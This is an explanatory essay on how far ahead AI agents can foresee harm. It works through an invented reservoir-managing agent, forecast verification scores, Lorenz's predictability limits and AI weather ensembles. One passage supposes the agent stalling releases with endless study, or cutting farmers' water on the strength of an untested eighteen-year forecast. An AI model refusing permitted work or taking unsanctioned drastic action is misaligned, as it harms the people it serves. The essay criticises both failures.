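# Harm-Avoidance Standards for AI Agents and the Limits of Prediction

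## Why does a harm-avoidance standard for AI need a time horizon?

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues goals by taking actions with little human direction. Definitions vary. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes an agent as a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them partly on its own, using tools when a goal requires them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions from computer science and identified four properties: autonomy, efficacy (roughly, how much the system can change its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. The first two matter most here. When a chatbot only answers questions, a person still decides what happens next, but an agent can make a payment or open a valve itself, so any thinking about the consequences has to happen before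 it acts.

A harm-avoidance standard is a rule about which harms an agent must look for before it acts, and what it must do about them. AI companies already write such rules. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, lists eight factors that affect how much weight a possible harm deserves, including how likely, severe and reversible it is, how many people it would affect, and whether they consented. The list does not include how soon the harm would occur. Under OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, a model minimizes harm by staying within firm safety limits and considering the "foreseeable consequences" of its actions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). That phrase leaves open how far ahead the model must look, and an agent can foresee almost nothing about the next century,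 even if it can foresee a good deal about the next hour.

Prediction also enters through the definition of harm. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) sets out two accounts. On the causal account, a decision harms a person if it is a cause of harm to her. On the counterfactual account, it harms her if she would have been better off had the agent not taken it. An agent that applies the counterfactual account before acting must forecast what will happen if it acts and what will happen if it doesn't, and both forecasts become less accurate further into the future.

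### Before the act and after it

The duty in a harm-avoidance standard applies before the act, when the agent has only a forecast to go on. For example, *Acting with AI* (2026), a proposal for how tort law (the law of compensation for wrongful injury) should treat AI agents, would require an agent to describe its plan and get the user's confirmation before any high-risk action, meaning one that is irreversible, affects third parties, or matters financially or legally. The agent's interface would also have to show confidence estimates and flag uncertainty whenever someone might rely on its recommendation for a consequential decision.

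Backward-looking accountability starts after the harm has happened and concerns which person or company answers for it. *Operational Agency* (2026) offers one such framework, for apportioning blame among the developers who built a system, the businesses that deployed it and the people who used it. But the think tank interface points to the "many hands" problem, in which so many parties help build, integrate and deploy an agent that it is difficult to hold any of them responsible.

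An AI agent's forecasts matter both to its forward-looking duty and to the backward-looking inquiry. *Operational Agency* treats an AI system's ability to predict outcomes as evidence of what was foreseeable, in the legal sense of what a reasonable person would have anticipated. Product liability cases provide a precedent, since manufacturers' internal risk assessments routinely serve as evidence of the hazards they knew about or could have known about. An agent's forecast may therefore be used as evidence in court years after the agent makes it.

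Still, a bad outcome doesn't prove that the decision was bad. If an agent puts the chance of an accident at 5% and the accident happens, the forecast may have been good, since a 5% forecast implies one accident in twenty such cases. Anthropic takes this view in a narrower case, where users give false reasons for a request. It holds that Claude behaves reasonably if it acts on a sensible reading of the information it has, even if that information later proves false.

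### An invented reservoir

Suppose a water authority puts an AI agent in charge of a reservoir. Every morning the agent checks the river gauges, the weather forecast and the demand for water, then decides how much to release. A large release can flood a town downstream three days later. It also leaves less water in the reservoir, so the region will run short in four months if the dry season is severe. Over twenty years, the pattern of releases affects where people settle. People build houses along a river that never seems to flood, and farmers who can't count on water sell their land and leave.

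The reservoir, the agent and the numbers are fictional. The case is useful because one decision has effects over three very different time spans, and because the agent can't avoid the risk of harm by doing nothing. Water that it holds back today takes up room it may need for the next storm.

### Too short and too long

Suppose an agent operating a dam is required to consider only harms that would occur within a week. Each morning of the wet season, it confirms that the day's release won't flood the town and opens the gates. By late summer, the reservoir is nearly empty. The agent could have foreseen this gradual harm by subtracting the outflow from the water in store and comparing the result with what the region uses in an ordinary summer, but the standard didn't require it to look that far ahead.

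*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that advanced agents, possibly billions of them, may make rapid small decisions that are "individually benign but collectively destructive". According to interface, some harms are systemic and observable only over time or at scale. These are warnings and not measurements, but the logic is sound. If an agent examines each act separately and looks only a short way ahead, every act can pass even though the acts together cause harm.

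Now suppose that, after the shortage, the water authority tells the agent to avoid causing any harm over the next twenty years. For almost any release, the agent can find some chain of events that leaves someone worse off. It might refuse to release water without endless further study, so the reservoir fills and then overflows in the next storm. Or it might act on a guess. If its model predicts that one farming valley will empty out in eighteen years, it might cut the valley's water now to supply a growing suburb. The farmers' loss is certain and immediate, while the benefit depends on an untested eighteen-year forecast. Anthropic warns against the first response, though mainly with conversations in mind. It says Claude should never treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe, because failing to provide information or complete legitimate work has its own downsides.

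In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett told a story that illustrates both failures. A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out. R1 knows the bomb is on the wagon too, but doesn't work out that the bomb will come out with it. Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. It has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and is working on another proof about the wheels, when the bomb explodes. The next model, R2D1, can tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones, but it sits outside the room listing the thousands it has decided to ignore until its bomb explodes as well.

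Dennett was writing about what AI researchers call the frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the philosopher Jerry Fodor's version: how does a robot's program determine which of its beliefs to re-evaluate when it starts on some course of action? The problem is more about how many things to check than how far ahead to look, since everything R1D1 was checking would have happened within moments. But a longer horizon makes it worse, because each consequence has consequences of its own. Agents built on today's language models don't work through deductions one at a time as R1D1 did, so the story illustrates the two failures better than it predicts how a modern agent would fail.

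A time horizon limits how far ahead the agent must look for harm. A horizon chosen by intuition, such as a month, may be far too long for one kind of effect and too short for another. The authority could choose better if it knew how accurate the agent's forecasts are at each distance into the future, and meteorologists have worked out how to measure that.

### Keeping score

A harm-avoidance standard must first specify the lead time, the time between making a forecast and the event it is about. In an example from the UN's Centre for Humanitarian Data, a rainfall forecast for June that comes out in April has a lead time of two months. ECMWF, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, follows World Meteorological Organization guidelines, which define the medium range as 3 to 10 days, the extended range as 10 to 30 days, and the long range as 30 days to two years. The reservoir's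 flood is at the short end of the medium range, its shortage is well inside the long range, and its effect on settlement is beyond the long range.

The base rate is how often an event happens in general. Suppose the authority's records show that 10 out of 100 large wet-season releases flooded streets in the town. The base rate is then 10%. Anyone can forecast 10% before every release without checking a gauge, so an agent that can't do better has no real foresight.

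A forecaster is well calibrated if stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Checking this requires a set of forecasts. A forecaster who gives 10% before every one of those 100 releases is perfectly calibrated over the set, but the town can't use the forecasts to tell which releases are more dangerous.

The Brier score captures more. To compute it, take the forecast probability, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), square the difference, and average over all the forecasts. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Skill is how much more accurate a forecast is than the base rate, and *Forecast verification*, a reference site that meteorologists maintain, gives the standard formula for it:

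$$\text{skill score} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier score of the forecast}}{\text{Brier score of the base rate}}$$

A score of 1 is perfect, 0 means no better than the base rate, and a negative score means worse.

Here is how it works for the reservoir. Forecasting 10% every time earns a Brier score of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Now suppose the agent reads the gauges and sorts the 100 releases into two groups:

| Agent's forecast | Releases | Floods | Sum of squared errors |
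|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20 | 8 | 8 × 0.36 + 12 × 0.16 = 4.80 |
| 2.5% | 80 | 2 | 2 × 0.950625 + 78 × 0.000625 = 1.95 |

The total is 6.75, so the Brier score over 100 forecasts is 0.0675. The skill score is 1 − 0.0675/0.09 = 0.25, which means the agent's forecasts have a quarter less error than forecasting the base rate every time. Even with this modest improvement, the town now knows that 8 of the 10 floods will come from a group of 20 releases.

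Overconfidence can undo all of this. Suppose a second agent has the same information as the first and sorts the releases into the same groups, but forecasts 90% for the first group and 0% for the second. Its Brier score is 0.118 and its skill score is about −0.31, so anyone using its probabilities would do better to use the base rate instead.

Scoring forecasts of rare disasters takes extra care. If a dam failure happens on one day in a thousand, an agent that always forecasts a zero chance gets a Brier score of 0.001, which looks excellent. *Forecast verification* warns that the rarer an event is, the easier it is to get a good Brier score without skill. The skill score corrects for this by comparing the agent's forecasts with the base rate, and it puts the zero-chance agent very slightly below zero. But the skill score is unstable on small samples, and rarer events require more forecasts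 for a reliable result.

Weather forecasts get worse as lead time grows, partly because the atmosphere is chaotic and small errors in the starting data spread. ECMWF's *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast* shows this for one set of forecasts from June 2019, which predicted whether temperatures in Europe would fall in the coldest third of their usual range. Their ROC score, on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance, was 0.859 for days 5 to 11. It was 0.593 for days 19 to 32, so most of the advantage over chance had gone.

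The authority could build up a record like this for the reservoir's flood within a few wet seasons. A record for the shortage would take longer, since there is only one dry season a year. A record for settlement would be almost impossible to build, because the first outcome arrives after twenty years and a century holds only five separate twenty-year periods. Meteorologists also have a physical theory of why their forecasts fail, and nobody has a comparably good theory of where people choose to live. Whether the methods of weather forecasting carry over to effects like settlement needs to be tested.

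An agent couldn't decide what to do from a record of forecasting skill alone, even a perfect one. *Forecast verification* separates the quality of a forecast from its value to someone making a decision. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season has high quality but little value. When missing an event has serious consequences, as with fog at an airport, forecasters may be justified in predicting it too often and accepting the false alarms.

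The reservoir case raises two easily confused questions. The first is how far ahead the agent, or the people who built and deployed it, can foresee the flood, the shortage and the change in settlement. This is a question of fact, and forecasters can work on it by comparing their predictions with what happens. The second is what the agent and those people owe to everyone affected at three days, four months and twenty years, given how much they can foresee at each point.

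## How far ahead can the weather be predicted, and what sets the limit?

The rain that falls after a release partly determines whether the town floods three days later, so the reservoir agent needs a weather forecast. Forecasters start with an estimate of the atmosphere's current state. A computer model calculates the state a short time later, uses that result to calculate the next one, and so on. The starting estimate always contains errors because instruments are imprecise and no network covers every cubic metre of air.

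Those errors matter mainly because they grow. The atmosphere is unstable, so two almost identical states, following the same physical laws, eventually turn into quite different weather. Forecasters can't tell which of the many states that fit their measurements is the real one, so beyond some point they can't tell which weather will follow.

### How errors double

Meteorologists measure how fast errors grow by running a model from two slightly different states and tracking how the runs diverge. In *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model* (1982), the MIT meteorologist Edward Lorenz did this with forecasts that ECMWF had already made for 100 winter days. The two starting states for each day were an estimate of the actual weather and the previous day's forecast for that day, and the model had already run forward from both. Small differences between the runs doubled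 about every 2.4 days. When he corrected the model's systematic faults and looked only at the Northern Hemisphere, where winter storms are most active, the doubling time fell to 1.85 days.

A doubling time is enough to work out a predictability horizon, the lead time beyond which a forecast falls below a stated standard. Call the doubling time $D$ and the initial error $E_0$. After $D$ days the error is $2E_0$, after $2D$ days it is $4E_0$, and after $t$ days it is

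$$E(t) = E_0 \times 2^{t/D}$$

The forecast stops being good enough when the error reaches the largest one the user can tolerate, $E_{tol}$. Setting $E(T) = E_{tol}$ and solving for $T$ gives the horizon:

$$T = D \times \log_2\left(\frac{E_{tol}}{E_0}\right)$$

The logarithm is the number of times the error can double before it reaches the tolerated limit. Suppose the error doubles every two days and starts at 1/64 of that limit. Since 64 is 2⁶, the error can double six times, and the horizon is 12 days. If forecasters halve the initial error, it can double once more, which extends the horizon by only two days.

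| Initial error as a share of the tolerated error | Doublings | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1/64 | 6 | 12 days |
| 1/128 | 7 | 14 days |
| 1/1,024 | 10 | 20 days |
| about 1/1,000,000 | 20 | 40 days |

Physicists usually write the formula with the Lyapunov time, the time an error takes to grow by a factor of *e* (about 2.72). *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (Angelidis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) gives the horizon as the Lyapunov time multiplied by the natural logarithm of the same ratio. A doubling time of two days corresponds to a Lyapunov time of about 2.9 days, and the horizon is still 12 days.

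The formula works only while errors are small. Their growth slows as they get bigger and stops once the forecast is no closer to the real weather than a randomly chosen state would be. Lorenz described this with the equation $dE/dt = aE - bE^2$, in which the first term produces the doubling and the second slows the growth. So the formula gives too short a horizon for a user who can tolerate errors close to the maximum.

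On this reasoning, forecasts have no final limit. Doubling the range from 20 days to 40 requires data about a thousand times more accurate, but the formula doesn't rule it out.

### Why better data stop helping

The models that produced those doubling times leave out thunderstorms, squall lines and dust whirls, or represent only their average effects. Errors in such small features should double in hours or minutes.

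Suppose forecasters could measure everything larger than 10 km perfectly and nothing smaller. Errors in the unmeasured clouds and eddies would soon cause errors in features just above 10 km, then in larger ones, and eventually in the storms that people want to forecast. If the forecasters could measure down to 5 km, the errors would start at a smaller scale, but they would reach 10 km quickly because small features change fast. Lutsko (2019), in *Why Can't We Predict the Weather More Than 2 Weeks in Advance?*, uses an example like this to show that each further refinement, to 2.5 km and then 1.25 km, extends the forecast by less than the one before.

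Some invented numbers show where this leads. If going from 10 km to 5 km gains six hours, and each further halving gains half as much as the last, the total gain in hours is

$$6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + \dots = 12$$

Even a sensor in every cubic centimetre of air would extend forecasts by less than 12 hours. More generally, if the first refinement of the measurements adds $a$ hours and each later one adds a fraction $r$ of the previous gain, with $r$ less than 1, then even unlimited refinements add a finite total of $a/(1-r)$ hours.

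*The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (Lorenz, 1969) makes this argument with a simple mathematical model of a fluid. In the model, two states that differ by a small observational error become as different as two randomly chosen states within a finite time, and that time "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". With numbers chosen to resemble the atmosphere, the limit of prediction was about an hour for motions the size of a cumulus cloud, a few days for the highs and lows on a weather map, and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

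Lorenz (1975) wrote in *Climatic Predictability* that errors at small scales reach full size within a fraction of a day. After a day or so, they have caused errors at larger scales of about one degree in temperature and one metre per second in wind. These larger-scale errors then double every three days, just as they would if they had been there from the start.

Tim Palmer and his co-authors argue in *The real butterfly effect* (2014) that Lorenz used the term to mean that some fluids cannot be forecast beyond a fixed time. This is a stronger claim than the one people often use the term for, which is only that small errors grow. If errors double at a steady rate, better instruments always extend the forecast horizon, but if there is a fixed limit, they eventually stop helping.

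In Lorenz's model, the forecast horizon is finite only if kinetic energy doesn't fall off too quickly from large scales to small ones. According to Rotunno and Snyder's *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* (2008), the main objection to the model is that Lorenz used an equation for two-dimensional flow but emphasized results for an energy distribution that falls off slowly. In the real atmosphere, energy falls off more steeply at the scale of highs and lows. Leung's thesis on the predictability barrier found, using simplified models, that this steeper falloff damps the fast error growth. The fast growth may appear only when global models resolve features a few kilometres across.

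Lecture slides from ECMWF (2017) point out that the 1969 model also has no deep convection, the process that drives thunderstorms. In practice, large-scale errors may matter more than small-scale ones. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that, in simulations of two winter storms, the initial errors were largest at the longest wavelengths, which suggests that regional forecasts may often fail because of errors in the large-scale weather. If this holds for more than these two storms, forecasters still have a good deal to gain from measuring large weather systems better.

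### Where the two-week figure came from

The two-week limit predates the 1969 argument and comes from a 1966 report by the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues, who were studying whether a global programme of weather observation was feasible. They tested the best models then available and settled on an error-doubling time of five days. According to *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* (2024), that figure came from one model, built by Yale Mintz and Akio Arakawa, and the panel extrapolated from it to a limit of about two weeks.

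By the horizon formula, two weeks is 2.8 doublings at five days each, which implies an initial error about one-seventh of the tolerated one. But doubling times tended to shrink as models became more realistic. Lorenz recounts that Joseph Smagorinsky got three days in 1969 with a model that included moisture, and Lorenz's own shortest figure, in 1982, was 1.85 days. With a doubling time of 1.85 days, 2.8 doublings take only about five days, and a two-week horizon would require an initial error about 1/190 of the tolerated one. The limit therefore depends on the quality of the data and how much error the user will accept, as well as on the atmosphere. *Exploring the Origin* compares the two-week limit to Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, because it is a reasonable extrapolation from early results but not a law of physics.

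Later researchers mostly put the limit somewhat further out. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, review the main estimates:

- Judt, in 2018 and 2020, and Selz, in 2019, ran pairs of nearly identical forecasts in models detailed enough to simulate thunderstorms. The differences levelled off after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 days in the tropics.
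- Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that cutting the initial error of current forecasts to a tenth would extend skill in the middle latitudes to about 15 days.
- Buizza and Leutbecher found in 2015 that ensembles, sets of forecasts from slightly different starting points, have skill to about 23 days, because averaging removes some of the random error.

These figures measure different things, so they don't contradict one another. A forecast stops being useful well before its errors stop growing, and an ensemble average leaves out detail that a single forecast is meant to predict.

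They also mix two kinds of limit. Intrinsic predictability is how far ahead a system could be forecast with near-perfect knowledge, and practical predictability is how far ahead it can be forecast with present data and models. Lorenz estimated both from the same set of ECMWF forecasts. He estimated the practical limit by comparing the forecasts with the weather that followed, and the intrinsic limit by comparing the model's forecasts with one another. The second method assumes that the model is a perfect copy of the atmosphere and that only the starting state is wrong. The gap between the two estimates showed how much forecasters could still gain from a better model. He concluded that ten-day forecasts could become as good as the seven-day forecasts of 1982, even if one-day forecasts got no better.

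Forecasters can measure the practical limit, but they can only estimate the intrinsic limit, because they have to use a model in place of the real atmosphere. A model that leaves out thunderstorms also leaves out the errors they cause.

### Forecasts made with hindsight

AI weather models have reopened the argument about the intrinsic limit. Most of them are neural networks that learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere follows another, rather than solving the equations of physics. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models have outperformed the best physics-based ones in forecasts up to ten days ahead, and run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster.

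Vonich and Hakim used one of them, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, to look for starting states that would produce accurate forecasts far beyond two weeks. They took two start times a day throughout 2020, 732 in all. For each one, they ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather, and calculated how a small change to each number in the starting state would change the error. Then they adjusted the starting state and tried again, hundreds of times. They first fitted two days of weather, then extended the period three days at a time, to a maximum of 14.

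The adjusted starting states cut the average squared error at ten days by 86%. All 732 forecasts improved, each by at least 77%. For a subset of 61 forecasts, the researchers extended the fitting to 32 days. They scored these by anomaly correlation, which measures how well a forecast matches the weather's departures from normal for the time of year. A perfect score is 1, and forecasters conventionally consider a forecast useful if it scores above 0.6. For the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, a standard measure of the large-scale flow about 5.5 km up, the adjusted forecasts stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days and were detectably better than the originals until day 33.

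Nobody could have made these forecasts in 2020, because the researchers found each starting state by working backwards from the weather that followed. They say they have no way of finding such states in real time. When they added the average adjustment from all 732 cases to every starting state, the error fell by only 1–2%, so almost all of the gain came from corrections specific to one start time. Fitting more than 14 days also took adjustments so fine that the researchers had to switch from 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits, to 64-bit ones, which is far more precision than any weather instrument provides.

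Some of the improvement came from compensating for GraphCast's faults. When the researchers fed the 732 adjusted starting states into a second AI model, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast, and some forecasts got worse. The comparison is a little unfair to the method because Pangu-Weather can accept only part of the adjusted information, but the researchers conclude that their corrections combine better starting data with fixes for GraphCast's errors.

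Even so, Vonich and Hakim question the intrinsic limit, suggesting that small-scale errors may affect the large scales only weakly. GraphCast's grid cells are about 100 km wide, too coarse to represent individual thunderstorms. If small-scale errors ruined every forecast within two weeks, no starting state should allow such a model to track the real weather for four weeks.

*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) defends the orthodox position that no model, AI or otherwise, can make skilful single forecasts of weather systems once the uncertainty in the starting state has grown to the size of ordinary weather variation. The 2020 experiment doesn't contradict this, because hindsight removed much of the uncertainty. It does challenge the stronger claim of 1969, but not conclusively. The fitting could adjust millions of numbers, so it may have found starting states that made GraphCast's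 forecasts accurate for the wrong reasons. The researchers reply that the forecasts had to match far more numbers than the fitting could adjust, which was only about 1.6% as many, and that the average correction makes physical sense. It strengthens the tropical circulation, which other evidence suggests their starting data underestimate.

### AI models without butterflies

GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and similar AI models differ from physics-based models in a way that bears on the dispute. In a physics-based model, smaller initial errors grow faster at first, which is why reducing them gains so little. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, confirmed earlier findings that AI models lack this behaviour. When they made tiny changes to the starting state, the differences in the AI models grew at the same slow rate whatever their size. In the physics-based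 models, the smallest differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two.

The researchers also trained networks to predict the weather backwards in time. A network trained on real weather data made useful "backcasts" 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days for its forecasts. Backcasting ought to be practically impossible, because friction and mixing erase information as time goes forward, and a physics-based model run in reverse amplifies tiny errors until the calculation fails.

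They trace both oddities to coarse training data. AI models typically learn from snapshots of the atmosphere taken hours apart, on grids that miss small features. The researchers tested this explanation with Lorenz 96, a set of equations in which 8 slow variables represent large-scale weather and 256 fast ones represent small-scale processes. They trained networks of identical design on different versions of the data. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast those variables well but had no butterfly effect. Networks trained on the full data behaved much more like the true system, with rapid error growth and backcasts that blew up, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

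The same trade-off appeared in real weather models. Pangu-Weather has four versions, which forecast in steps of 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. The 24-hour version made useful forecasts up to 9.3 days ahead, compared with 2.0 days for the 1-hour version. But small errors grew in the 1-hour version much as they do in a physics-based model.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest that a network trained on coarse data could forecast better, despite having less information, because it learns how small features affect large ones on average. It can account for the heat that thunderstorms carry upwards, for example, without having to forecast each thunderstorm and let the mistakes spread. In the Lorenz 96 experiment, large-scale errors grew about eight times more slowly in the network trained on coarse data than in the true system.

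The Pangu-Weather result could also be explained by errors that the network itself adds at each step, separate from any butterfly effect. The 1-hour version has to process its own output 48 times to forecast two days ahead, while the 24-hour version reaches nine days in nine steps. The 1-hour version also produced more small-scale variation than the real data contain, which the researchers saw as a warning sign, and they don't claim that its rapid error growth is the true butterfly effect. The Lorenz 96 experiment gives clearer evidence, but it uses a highly simplified model of the atmosphere.

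Other researchers have attributed the missing butterfly effect to, among other causes, training that rewards a network for predicting the average of all possible outcomes, which blurs fine detail. Hassanzadeh and colleagues reply that networks trained this way did show rapid error growth once they had complete data, while AI models that avoid blurring still lacked it. Chen and colleagues found that in four AI models that generate ensembles, errors spread from small scales to large ones, as they should, but the models reproduced the rapid early growth poorly. This evidence is limited because they used a single start date, and in three of the four models the small-scale differences were already near their maximum at the start, which left little room for growth.

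There is also dispute over what the lack of a butterfly effect in AI models implies about the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim suggest that the models may lack rapid small-scale error growth because it matters little to large-scale weather. The Lorenz 96 experiment weakens that inference. Its equations have a butterfly effect, but networks trained on coarse data failed to reproduce it, so the lack of the effect in an AI model is poor evidence that the real system lacks it.

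When an agent has to judge how far ahead it can forecast, the water authority should compare the agent's past forecasts with what happened, rather than relying on whether repeated runs from slightly different starting points agree. If the model suppresses the growth of small errors, the runs may still agree after the forecast has become unreliable.

### What a horizon belongs to

How far ahead the weather can be predicted depends on which quantity is being forecast. The long horizons in these studies are mostly for pressure patterns several kilometres up, and Lorenz warned that his estimates might be quite unrealistic for tropical rainfall. A harm-avoidance standard therefore should not use this research to require every agent to look two weeks ahead. The reservoir fills with rain, so the authority needs to know how well the agent forecasts rain, and ultimately the river.

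How far ahead weather can be predicted also depends on its scale. By the 1969 estimates, a single cloudburst over the dam is predictable about an hour ahead, and the larger storm system that produces it a few days ahead. ECMWF has issued seasonal forecasts since 1997 and monthly ones since 2004, and it says forecasts can extend beyond two weeks if forecasters carefully define the scales they want to predict. An agent might therefore have good reason to lower the reservoir before a wet spell without being able to know which afternoon will bring the worst rain.

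The forecasting system matters just as much. If the authority replaced the 24-hour version of Pangu-Weather with the 1-hour version, perhaps because hourly detail seemed safer for managing floods, the horizon for large-scale weather could shrink from nine days to two even though the climate and the river hadn't changed. A horizon measured on ordinary weather may also not hold for extreme weather such as a record flood, which the town most needs the agent to foresee. Hassanzadeh and colleagues point to studies in which AI models failed to forecast unprecedented extremes.

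The authority should therefore measure how far ahead the agent can predict each kind of harm, and measure again whenever the model or its data change. It should base its expectations of the agent on the practical limit. If researchers later find a starting state from which the agent could have predicted a flood four weeks ahead, the authority shouldn't count this as a failure by the agent, because nobody could have identified that state before the flood.

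## What can still be predicted when a single forecast fails?

Suppose a single run of a weather model predicts that the river will be 10 cm below the top of the town's flood wall on Thursday. The reservoir agent can't tell from this whether a flood is very unlikely or almost as likely as not. Forecasters therefore run the model many times, varying whatever they are unsure of, and count how often each outcome occurs. The set of runs is called an ensemble, and each run is a member.

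### Fifty forecasts instead of one

ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, IFS ENS, has 50 members plus a control run that starts from the centre's best estimate of the atmosphere. The 50 members start from slightly different states, each plausible given the observations. ECMWF also varies the model. Any weather model has to approximate clouds and turbulence with formulas whose constants nobody knows exactly, so the centre uses a scheme that changes some of these constants at random. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) credits this scheme with better forecasts of temperature and wind near the ground. Other ensembles combine entirely different models.

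The reservoir agent can feed each member's rainfall into a model of the river. If the town floods in 15 of the 50 runs, the estimated chance of a flood is 15/50, or 30%. With only 50 members, this estimate has a standard error of about 6 percentage points even if the models are perfect. A small ensemble can also miss rare events entirely. If the true chance of a dam-threatening storm is 1%, the probability that none of the 50 members contains one is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. So an agent that finds no such storm in its 50 forecasts shouldn't conclude that the chance is zero.

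AI ensembles produce varied forecasts in other ways. Google DeepMind's GenCast starts each 12-hour step with random noise and refines it into a possible state of the atmosphere, based on the previous two states (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, *GenCast*, 2023). Different noise produces a different ensemble member. Its successor FGN, which Google runs as WeatherNext 2, uses four networks. Their differences represent uncertainty about the right model, while random numbers inside each network represent what the weather data leave out (Alet, Price and colleagues, *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, 2025). ECMWF's AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, also adds noise inside the network. Even its control run includes this noise, according to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational*.

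FGN and AIFS ENS learn by minimizing the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which extends the Brier score from yes-or-no events to quantities such as river height. Choose a height, compute the Brier score for the event that the river stays below it, and add up the results over all possible heights. For an ensemble with members $x_i$ and an outcome $y$, this comes to

$$\text{CRPS} = \text{average of } |x_i - y| \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{average of } |x_i - x_j|$$

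The first term is the members' average distance from the outcome, and the second is half their average distance from one another. A lower score is better. Because of the second term, a network that produces 50 copies of its best guess scores no better than if it had produced one. It scores better in the long run if its members spread out when the weather is uncertain and stay close together when it isn't.

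### Checking the 30%

The share of ensemble members that predict an event is a trustworthy probability only if the real weather behaves like one more member. The simplest check compares the spread, which is how far members typically lie from their average, with the error, which is how far that average typically lies from the outcome. In a good ensemble, the two match over many forecasts. If the spread is smaller than the error, the ensemble is overconfident.

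*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) reports that IFS ENS forecasts of temperatures near the ground in 2022 had only 65–70% of the spread they needed at short lead times and about 88% at five days. GenCast and FGN came much closer to the right amount. ECMWF lists the opposite problem among the known issues of AIFS ENS, which has had too much spread between days 2 and 8, for example in temperatures about 1.5 km up.

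An ensemble with the same spread every day could match the error on average, but it wouldn't help users identify risky days. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues therefore sort forecasts into groups by spread and check whether the groups with more spread also have larger errors. The relationship was only moderate at day 1, but the leading models captured it well by day 6. Haiden (2026) found in *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* that, for temperature at day 5, spread was a useful guide to each day's error averaged over a large area. The water authority would have to check whether this holds for a single river basin.

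A reliability diagram tests the agent's probabilities by plotting how often the town flooded when the agent forecast about 10%, 30%, 50% and so on. Points on the diagonal mean good calibration. If the agent forecast 30% on 200 occasions and floods followed on 90 of them, the point lies at 45%, well above the diagonal, so the authority should treat the agent's 30% as 45% until someone fixes the model. This correction works only for harms that happen often enough to give the diagram enough data.

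### How far the AI ensembles reach

In tests on 2019 weather, GenCast had a significantly better CRPS than IFS ENS on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. ECMWF put AIFS ENS into operation in July 2025 and replaced it with a second version in May 2026. Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025* reports that ECMWF's AI systems typically cut medium-range errors by 5–15% compared with its physics-based ones. For rain, the gain was about 10%, equivalent to an extra half-day to a day of lead time. AIFS ENS did worse than IFS ENS high in the atmosphere, but forecasts at that height matter little for managing a reservoir.

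| Lead time | What was forecast | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | Hottest 1% of temperatures | GenCast and FGN about 30% better than IFS ENS | Wessel and colleagues |
| 3 days | All temperatures | GenCast 17% and FGN 25% better than IFS ENS | Wessel and colleagues |
| 5 days | Hottest 1% of temperatures | GenCast and FGN 14–18% better than IFS ENS | Wessel and colleagues |
| About 7 days | Daily rainfall | IFS ENS skill falls to about 10% | Haiden and colleagues |
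| 5 weeks | Unusually high temperatures | Some skill remains | Haiden |

Most of these figures compare one forecast with another, so they don't show how much the better one can predict. The rainfall figure is more useful for a harm-avoidance standard. After a week, the ensemble's daily rain forecasts have only about a tenth less error than the base rate, and AI's gain of half a day to a day changes this only slightly.

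### When the members agree and are wrong

London broke its July heat record on 19 July 2022. Four and a half days earlier, IFS ENS and the AI ensembles had given similar forecasts. As the day approached, the members of IFS ENS drew closer together, which normally signals growing certainty, but they converged on a temperature that was too low. In the forecasts issued 36 and 12 hours ahead, all 50 members predicted a lower temperature than London reached.

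Members that share a model also share its faults. Suppose all of them have a common error $b$, and the rest of each member's error is independent and random with variance $\sigma^2$. The squared error in the average of $N$ members is then, on average,

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

Adding members to an ensemble reduces the random error in its average but not the error all members share. With a shared error of 2°C and random errors of 3°C, the average's expected squared error is 4.18°C² with 50 members and just over 4°C² with 5,000. The spread among members reflects only the random part, which is another reason to judge an agent by its past results rather than by how well its forecasts agree.

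Using several AI models may help less than it seems to. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) found that three leading models tended to err on the same events, perhaps because they were trained on the same data.

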